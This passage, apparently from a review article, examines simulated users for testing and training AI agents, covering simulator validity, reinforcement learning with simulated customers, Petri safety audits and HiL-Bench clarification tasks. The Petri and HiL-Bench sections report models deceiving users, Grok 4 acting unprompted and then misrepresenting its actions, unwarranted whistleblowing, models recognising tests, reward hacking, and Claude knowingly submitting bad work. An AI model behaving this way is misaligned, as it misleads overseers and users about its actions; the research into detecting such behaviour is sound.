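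Poor role-playing also explains part of the gap between simulated and real customers. The agent succeeded in 22% of conversations with UserLM as the customer and 61% with people. When Kantharuban and Mueller excluded failures caused by the customer or the test environment, the rates rose to 70% with UserLM and 75% with people. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 9 points to 6.

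Clearer instructions are sometimes enough to stop a simulator from breaking the rules of the conversation. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, the simulator broke these rules in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several actions at once. After the instructions were revised to spell out the order of the customer's actions, it broke them in none.

### Ten deliberate defects

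A measure of simulator quality should fall when the simulator gets worse. Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately adding defects to simulated users. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, documents and designs. A language model wrote a profile of each user, covering the goal, firm requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping, and GPT-5.6 Terra played that user in a session with a new agent. Each session ran once with a normal simulated user, as a control, and once with a defective one. Both runs used the same opening request, files and agent.

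The researchers counted a defect as detected if at least one measure in an evaluation suite was reliably lower for the defective sessions than for the controls. The table gives the results for three suites, which they adapted to their own data: SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues; VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users; and SWE-Together, which replays programmers' sessions.

| Defect in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
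|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied even with good work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops early | No | No | Yes |
| States all requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
| Forgets firm requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switches language | Yes | Yes | No |
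| Helps the agent find and fix bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six defects and VISTA detected five. Together, the three would have detected nine. A fourth suite, based on the User-Sim Index of Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, detected none. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this suite because it had only one measure, while the others had three to seven and needed only one to fall. Its measure also had to fall in at least 97.5% of random samples of 100 sessions. It came close for the change in writing style, falling in 91% of samples.

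None of the four suites detected the user who favoured one agent by excusing its errors and praising imperfect work. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues built their own suite, which detected this user by a narrow margin. Its agreement with a reference ranking of agents fell by 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. SimulatorArena's agreement fell by 0.03, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

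In about two-thirds of the paired sessions, the overall scores for SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were higher for the user who approved broken work than for the control. This is partly because some of these measures describe how well the agent did. SWE-Together, for instance, gives a better score when there are fewer corrections and signs of frustration. That makes sense for comparing agents with the same user, but it also lets a simulated user score well by never complaining.

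Detecting a defect across hundreds of sessions is much easier than spotting a single bad session. Even with the researchers' best measure, a cut-off that let through only 5% of sessions with an individual defect, such as a changed goal or forgotten requirements, also rejected 90% of the controls. Two human raters who compared defective sessions with their controls did little better than guess, picking out the defective one 56% of the time. They managed only 68% when the simulated user had switched language. That change should be easy to see, so the raters may not have known what to look for.

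### Rankings, populations and individual sessions

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues organised their own test suite into three levels. The ranking level checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. A language model labels each user's reactions as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the work. An agent's satisfaction score rises with acceptances and session endings and falls with corrections and rejections. The researchers rank the agents by this score and compare that ranking with a reference ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

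Population-level comparisons look at simulated and real users as groups, covering what kinds of request they make, how long and varied their messages are, how they react to the agent's errors, and how much of the important information they supply. Individual-level comparisons set each simulated session against the real one it is based on, to check whether the simulated user kept the same goal, requirements and manner.

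A simulator can do well at the population level and badly at the individual level, because errors can cancel out across a group. Researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions and scored them out of 100.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profiles with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
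| Profiles with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to act as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. This measure is the share of agent pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the simulator reversed six of the 36 pairs. The Sonnet 5 simulator, which was the most realistic at the population level, reversed ten.

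One session shows how a realistic simulated user can fail to tell agents apart. The real user had asked for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. The simulated user called two agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered two image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere.

The suite has faults too. Its controls lasted longer than real sessions, so making them stop too early made them look more realistic and raised the population score. An individual-level measure barely detected this defect. Some judgments of individual sessions are also debatable. In another YouTube session, the real user chose a channel about alternative history after the agent suggested it, while the simulated user, working with a different agent, chose one about internet mysteries. The suite's judge labeled this a major change of goal, but a real person might also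 have chosen differently if offered different ideas.

All eight authors are affiliated with Arena, which ranks AI models and so has an interest in how researchers judge rankings. They also chose the ten defects and designed the suite that detected all ten, so that result needs independent testing, preferably with defects the designers had not seen.

### Choosing between two similar agents

Before releasing an agent, developers often have a simulator talk to several candidates and a judge model score the conversations. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared such scores with the results of τ²-bench's own grading program. They tested 25 agents from six providers, counting the same model at two temperature settings as two agents. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.94.

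That figure is high partly because the agents' success rates varied widely, from 28% to 87%. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 percentage points apart, the judge preferred the worse agent in under 1% of pairs. When the gap was smaller, it preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, with a confidence interval from 12% to 50%. Companies often choose between close candidates, such as two versions of the same agent.

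The judge gave GPT-5.4 a higher average score than Claude Opus 4.6 (5.62 out of 7, compared with 5.03), but GPT-5.4 completed fewer of the tasks (77%, compared with 84%). If those completion rates held with real customers, an airline that chose GPT-5.4 for its higher score would have 700 more failures in every 10,000 conversations than if it had chosen Opus.

The airline can't be sure that Opus is better either, because each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 500 separate conversations with each agent, roughly three times as many as Bodhwani and colleagues had. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore come from uncertainty about which agent is better. Averaging four judges did not help. Declining to rank agents whose scores were too close cut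 the error rate to 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

A judge's criteria also affect how well its ratings reflect the agent's success. Three people rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction. Of the 40 they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. Of the conversations the judge rated highly, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all those it scored. The judge did better because it could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and was instructed to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. The weak link between satisfaction and success here is a reason for caution about Hengguang Zhou and colleagues' reference ranking, which is based on users' satisfaction.

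### Valid rankings and valid success rates

A simulator that adds 15 points to every agent's success rate ranks the agents correctly but gets every rate wrong. A simulator that is never more than 2 points off gives useful rates, but it can still misorder two agents whose rates are a point apart. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, therefore recommends comparing simulated users with real ones using a statistic that measures agreement in the actual rates.

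Agents' rankings have changed less than their success rates when researchers switched simulators. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated their ranking with GPT-5.4 as the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. In a smaller experiment with identical retail tasks, the same switch lowered the average success rate from 32% to 21%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training the model of that name, compares four agents with three different simulators. One agent scored 57.0% on retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. The four agents ranked in the same order on telecom tasks with all three simulators, but the leader on airline tasks changed.

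Search systems show a similar pattern. The simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 of them in much the same order as the US standards agency NIST had, with a Kendall correlation of 0.66. It was most reliable where the systems differed clearly. When the comparison included two more systems, the simulator ranked one of them tenth, whereas NIST had ranked it third.

Functional fidelity is enough to check specific behaviour, such as whether an agent asks for identification before opening an account. The simulator has to withhold identification until the agent asks for it, but need not resemble a typical customer. Fidelity to the population matters for questions about customers as a group, such as how much they volunteer to the agent. Developers need fidelity to the individual to replay one customer's failed session and find out whether a change to the agent would have helped that person.

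A valid ranking is enough to choose between clearly different agents or to reject an update that makes an agent much worse. To choose between close candidates, a company needs more conversations or a trial with real customers. The correlation of 0.94 is also limited evidence about real customers, because the judge and the program both scored simulated conversations. The two scores largely agree, but real customers might still do better with a lower-ranked agent.

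A company needs accurate success rates to decide whether an agent is good enough to run unattended, or how many staff it needs to handle failures. If an agent fails 20% of the time with simulated customers but 35% with real ones, an airline with 10,000 conversations a day would prepare for 2,000 failures and get 3,500, even if the simulation had correctly ranked that agent as the best available. The airline also cannot safely apply a standard correction to simulated results. When Bodhwani and colleagues adjusted their judge's scores for customer type, the ranking improved on the data used for the adjustment but became slightly worse on customer types they had left out.

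## Simulated users in training and in tests before release

A simulated customer that volunteers too much information can raise an agent's test score. If developers also train the agent with that customer, the agent may never learn to ask for the information it needs.

### From conversation to update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on all 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. Before this, the agents learned basic tool use from about 2,000 example conversations.

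For each task, the software starts eight separate conversations. In each one, the agent talks to the simulated customer and makes tool calls on a working database, for up to 30 turns. A program then gives the conversation a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. The update depends on how each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

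If two of the eight conversations succeed, *A* is about 1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the others. The update makes the agent's own words and tool calls in the two successes more likely, and those in the six failures less likely. It skips the customer's messages and the tool results, so the agent learns only its own part. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every *A* is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. This can happen when the simulator makes a task too easy or too hard.

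Every step in a successful conversation gets the same credit, including mistakes the agent later corrected. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar training method that addresses this by taking credit away from any turn that breaks a rule or moves the database further from the correct state.

Zhao and colleagues went through the tasks 25 times, or about 33,000 conversations for each agent. Holding that many conversations with human customers would be very expensive. For comparison, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations in their study with people. The table shows the largest agent's success rates in tests where GPT-4.1 played the customer.

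| Tasks | Original model | After example conversations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The agent had trained on the retail and airline tasks, so part of its gain there may come from learning those tasks. It had not trained on telecom, where it scored only 3.5 points above the original model, but it gained 10 points on ACEBench Agent, another set of tool-use tasks it hadn't seen. The training also seems to have made the agents more consistent, since they completed a larger share of tasks in all eight attempts, though this was on the training tasks and with the training simulator.

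The reward leaves out some things customers care about. Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. Under their reward, an agent could return Mei Davis's water bottle without telling her what the exchange would have saved, and still receive the full reward. They also used the original tasks, which contained faulty expected answers, so the reward sometimes penalised good service.

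As training went on, the agents transferred fewer customers to human staff. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents were relying less on a tool that contributes little to finishing a task. But transferring a task the agent could have completed gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong refund. The training therefore gives the agent no reason to hand over a doubtful case instead of guessing, although a wrong refund costs a real shop more than a needless transfer.

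### Scoring a reply by what follows it

An agent that asks a good question has not yet solved anything, so a reward for the immediate reply can favour a hasty answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulated user to estimate what a reply leads to. For each possible reply *m*, GPT-4o-mini played the user in several short continuations of the conversation, and the reward was their average score:

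$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\left[S - \min(\lambda L,\,1) + E\right]$$

*S* measures how well the conversation achieves the user's goal, and *E* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. *L* is the amount of text, and λ sets the penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead balanced results and computation well.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The trained model first asked how the user wanted the text split. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred the original model's because it seemed more complete. The reward based on continuations was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a correct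 function.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on document editing, coding and maths. They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants: the original model, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, or the trained model.

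Training raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6%. People with the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model, and 15.6% less than those whose assistant had only the prompt. Of the trained model's users, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained model had faults too, such as asking a participant to repeat information.

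This is good evidence that practice with a simulated user can help real people, at least with writing. But the assistant had no tools, and participants judged their own documents. The trained model may also ask too many questions on other tasks. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

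### Training on role-players and on real users' messages

Wu and colleagues compared a trained assistant with untrained ones, so their study can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, changed only the simulator. Each run started from the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and used the same training method and the same two judge models to score conversations.

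One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. The other was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two anonymous assistants side by side. They took at least five turns, each time choosing the better reply and continuing from it.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
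|---|---|---|
| Trained on the role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on the WildChat simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the WildChat simulator vs trained on the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on the role-player made no detectable difference to people's preferences. Training on the WildChat simulator produced a real but modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no preference.

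Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator, and people did like their assistant. Suh and colleagues modelled their user study on Wu and colleagues' study, so the tasks are unlikely to explain the difference in results. But the two teams used different starting models and rewards. Wu and colleagues' reward was based on comparing the result with a reference solution, with a penalty for long conversations. A role-player may be good enough when the reward is based on the work itself, though neither study tested this.

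Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. Giving it real opening messages or varied personalities produced assistants that did better on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, but still not as well as the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator. Basing the role-player on a larger model did not help significantly. Enlarging the WildChat simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. Greater size probably helps a model trained on real messages imitate real users more closely, but only makes a role-player write better.

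The WildChat simulator helped most in creative writing, role playing and editing. In maths and coding, its results did not differ significantly from the role-player's. This fits the idea that simulated users teach a model more about dealing with people than about solving problems.

### Learning the simulator's habits

An agent's reward depends on how the simulator responds, so training favours whatever works on that simulator. If a certain phrase always gets a simulated customer to list her order number, address and preferred refund, the agent will learn to use it, even though a real customer may answer "I am not sure".

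*LOGIGEN* tests this by training two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, one with a very predictable customer (temperature 0.1) and the other with a more varied one (temperature 1.0). Rewards rose faster and higher for the agent with the predictable customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have kept training the agent that ended up doing worse with GPT-4.1.

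Suh and colleagues found the same weakness when they paired their assistants with different simulators. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row uses a second WildChat simulator, trained on later conversations that none of the assistants had encountered.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on the role-player | Trained on the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
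| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-player acts as the user, but their scores are almost 10 points apart with the second WildChat simulator. People also preferred the assistant that scored higher with that simulator. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a useful check before a more expensive trial with people, as long as the new simulator behaves differently.

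Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, applied this check to agents trained on some or all of eight kinds of interactive task. Their 9-billion-parameter simulator learned from human conversations, from people's notes on why they wrote each message, and from practice at 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine other simulators. The agent trained with their simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The gain ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

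Those tests used no real people, so they show only that the agent did better with unfamiliar simulators, which may share some of the same faults. A simulator can be useful for training but poor at ranking agents, as MIMESIS was in Hengguang Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

A simulator can also supply the reward. Phan and colleagues had their simulator write down the user's private thoughts, which a second model turned into coaching notes on the agent's replies. Using these notes in training raised the average score to 31.1. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on a simulator's own reward did better than those trained on a separate judge's scores, and needed much less computing. But if the simulator is wrong about what people want, the agent practices on unrealistic conversations and is also rewarded for the wrong replies.

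Task rewards alone don't solve this. Jain and Sandhu point out that training can reinforce conversations in which the customer volunteered everything, because the agent still gets its full reward. They did not train any agents to measure the effect. The studies with people leave a similar gap, since both tested writing assistants rather than agents that can cancel a booking or issue a refund.

### Tests of conduct with Petri

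Before releasing a model, developers also want to know how it behaves when a user asks for something harmful, or when it could deceive someone without being caught. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. One model, the auditor, plays the user in a conversation of many turns with the model under test, called the target. The auditor also invents the results of the target's tool calls. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation.

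Each test starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the situation the auditor should create. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers collect a wide range of ideas for these instructions, some from real incidents, then write drafts and try them on a few models. They read the resulting conversations and revise any instruction that the auditor carried out badly. In some scenarios, the target's professional duties conflict with its ethics, or it receives private information that could clear someone of blame.

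The auditor bases each message on the target's replies rather than a script, and it can return to an earlier point and try another approach. This lets it find behaviour that nobody wrote a specific test for, but results are harder to repeat because the auditor may generate different details each time.

For the January 2026 results, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions on each target model, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judge models scored each target's 362 conversations on traits such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action without being asked. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped them do harm. Grok 4 stood out for acting on its own initiative and then misrepresenting what it had done. This matters for human oversight because a supervisor who asks the agent what happened would get a false answer.

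The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* describes earlier tests of 14 models, which also found deception and whistleblowing. Some models reported supposed misconduct even when the scenario made clear that the conduct was harmless.

A company can't use these scores to estimate how often an agent will misbehave in use. Anthropic notes that the scores depend on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave, and recommends using them to compare models. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a behaviour appeared in none of 362 independent conversations, its true rate in conversations like those could still be as high as 0.8%.

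The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that its results would not depend on an AI company. Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without the other, and connects Petri to Bloom, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 seed instructions.

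### When a model recognises the test

A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, so its good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it will act after release. Bad behavior is also harder to interpret, because the model may not take the harm seriously if it thinks the situation is fictional.

Anthropic separates clues that a model is being tested into those that come from the scenario itself, such as giving the model unusual authority, and those that come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Removing the first kind would defeat the purpose of the test. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seed instructions with more concrete detail. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and prompts the auditor to replace any that seem unrealistic.

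| Change | Median fall in recognition, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 21.7% |
| Classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative reductions, so recognition remained at about half its earlier rate in the typical Claude model. Anthropic also counted only cases in which the target stated that it was in a test, so the results exclude any recognition that the target did not write down.

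Making the scenarios more realistic also led several models to take less unprompted action, apparently because they missed the opportunity, which now came later and among routine material. A lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer than the earlier test suggested.

Another way to measure realism is to show a model a test conversation beside a real one and ask which is real. If it can't tell, it should pick the test half the time. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. In tests for reward hacking, meaning getting credit for a task by cheating, this raised the share of test conversations mistaken for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly. Recognising the tests may have had little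 influence on cheating, or the models may still have been able to recognise too many of them for a difference to show.

Dish, an addition to Petri, tests the target inside the real software it uses after release, such as Anthropic's coding program Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs, the software supplies its own instructions and tools. The auditor therefore has less to invent but still has to interact with the software as a human user would.

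*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares Dish with ordinary Petri on re-creations of 50 harmless tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the target. Dish's conversations seemed more realistic than Petri's in 59.2% of direct comparisons. When compared with real conversations, they seemed more realistic only 13.6% of the time, and whether Dish did better than Petri on this measure depended on which model played the auditor.

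The same researchers also had the auditor redraft its messages after the target criticised their realism. The targets then mentioned being in a test about half as often, but test conversations still passed for real ones less than half the time. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the two Claude models gave in more easily to realistic pressure from a user, and that redrafting made the scenarios GPT-5.5 faced less harmful. If so, the scores changed partly because redrafting altered what the simulated user asked for, and not only because it hid the test better.

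## Benchmarks that let an agent ask for help

In some benchmarks, the simulated person is a colleague instead of a customer. The colleague knows something the agent needs and reveals it only if the agent asks. These benchmarks test whether an agent notices that it lacks information and can finish the work once it has the answers.

### Tasks with deliberate gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 tasks in two existing benchmarks. In half of the tasks, the agent must change real software, and in the other half it must answer a question by writing a database query. Annotators removed information the agent needed, made it vague or contradicted it, leaving three to five gaps in each task and 1,131 in total.

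About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced programmer could fill by guessing. Trinh and colleagues also kept a task only if models almost never passed it without help and at least one model usually passed it with every gap filled.

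An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs, because most gaps become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had full access, and 11% when it could read the tasks and ask questions but could not look at the databases.

The agent asks through a tool called ask_human, which uses a Llama 3.3 model to compare the question with the list of gaps for that task. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the exact missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. A question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one, so the agent has to ask at least one question per gap.

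### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste the colleague's time. Trinh and colleagues' main score, Ask-F1, penalises this by combining two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

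Suppose an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps, and four of the questions are relevant and resolve four gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas their ordinary average is 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

Unlike Horvitz's formula, Ask-F1 treats every gap as equally important and every question as equally burdensome. Equal weights are reasonable in HiL-Bench, where any unfilled gap makes the agent fail the task, but they would be less suitable for an airline's agent.

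### Scores from April to December 2026

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) reported that models given all the information passed between 64% and 91% of tasks within three tries, depending on the model and the type of task. When the models had to decide what to ask, the best results were 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks. The table uses the paper's revised version, which appeared no later than May 2026 and gives slightly different figures.

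| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
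| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent has to fill every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would have a 36% chance of passing at least once in three tries, close to Opus's 39.3% on database tasks. Its chance of passing all three times would be about 0.3%, so even the best score in the table is compatible with very poor reliability.

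Scores have risen a lot since then. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%. These figures are unlabeled but appear to be the share of all tasks passed within three tries. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

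Better models account for only part of the rise, because the scores of existing models also went up. Claude Opus 4.6's combined pass rate rose from 24% in the spring to 38.3% on the December leaderboard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 20% to 35.3%. Scale Labs may have changed how it runs the test. Developers could also have trained on the tasks, two-thirds of which are public. Still, the leading model's score is now about twice that of Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, so the claim from April that no leading model can identify when to ask is out of date.

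### How the spring models failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models seldom asked for help. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, although these tasks averaged four gaps. Both this model and GPT-5.4 usually made a wrong assumption early and based later steps on it. In one case, GPT-5.4 read that a database column did not exist and then wrote a query that used it.

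Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task but only 2.7 per coding task. Many of its database questions were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 explored the longest, using up to five times as many tokens (pieces of text) as other models, but often failed to take the decisive step. Sometimes it wrote that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway.

Elfeki and colleagues emphasise that last behaviour, reporting that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", a category that includes pursuing the wrong goal and knowingly submitting bad work. But that is only nine of 20 attempts at database tasks, and Claude had no tool for asking for help in those attempts. When it had the tool, the count was eight of 20. This is weak evidence that Claude notices its doubts but won't ask about them.

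These tests ran the models in SWE-agent, a research harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested software that programmers use in their work. With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, asked 0.5 questions per attempt and passed 7% of tasks within three tries. When the researchers told it that it must ask questions and would fail if it didn't, and gave it a separate tool for asking them, it asked 4.7 questions per attempt and passed 53%.

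Customised instructions raised Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. The most effective instruction was a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. The software was partly to blame, since some of these products discourage or block questions once the agent has started writing code.

Telling an agent to ask more questions can raise its HiL-Bench score because every task has something to ask about. On a fully specified task, the same instruction could lead to needless questions. Precision partly accounts for these, but HiL-Bench never tests whether an agent can recognise that it should ask nothing.

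### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents complete and incomplete versions of 500 software problem reports from SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote the incomplete versions by rewriting each report as a vague summary. A second GPT-4o played the person who had reported the problem. It had the full report and a list of the files that needed changing, and it replied "I don't have that information" to any question this information didn't answer.

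To measure how much answers help, the researchers first required agents to ask questions. This raised success rates by up to 74% in relative terms, compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

They then made questions optional and randomly gave the agent either the full report or the summary. The next table shows how often models asked when they had the full report ("needless") and how often they failed to ask when they had only the summary ("missed"). They told models either to ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that success depended on asking (the strong prompt).

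| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the strong prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama mostly asked more often, whether or not anything was missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often, and Qwen never asked. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The summaries were also unusually bare. Vague reports in practice more often include a code snippet or an error message, so a model that can't spot these gaps would probably do worse on subtler ones.

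Asking more questions didn't guarantee better results. When the models were required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much new information from four questions as Qwen did from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked where the relevant files were, got the answer, and then searched for them anyway.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives a model little guidance during a task, so they split it into smaller rewards. The model gains 0.3 for a question that addresses a gap and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or asks about a gap already resolved. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it has found.

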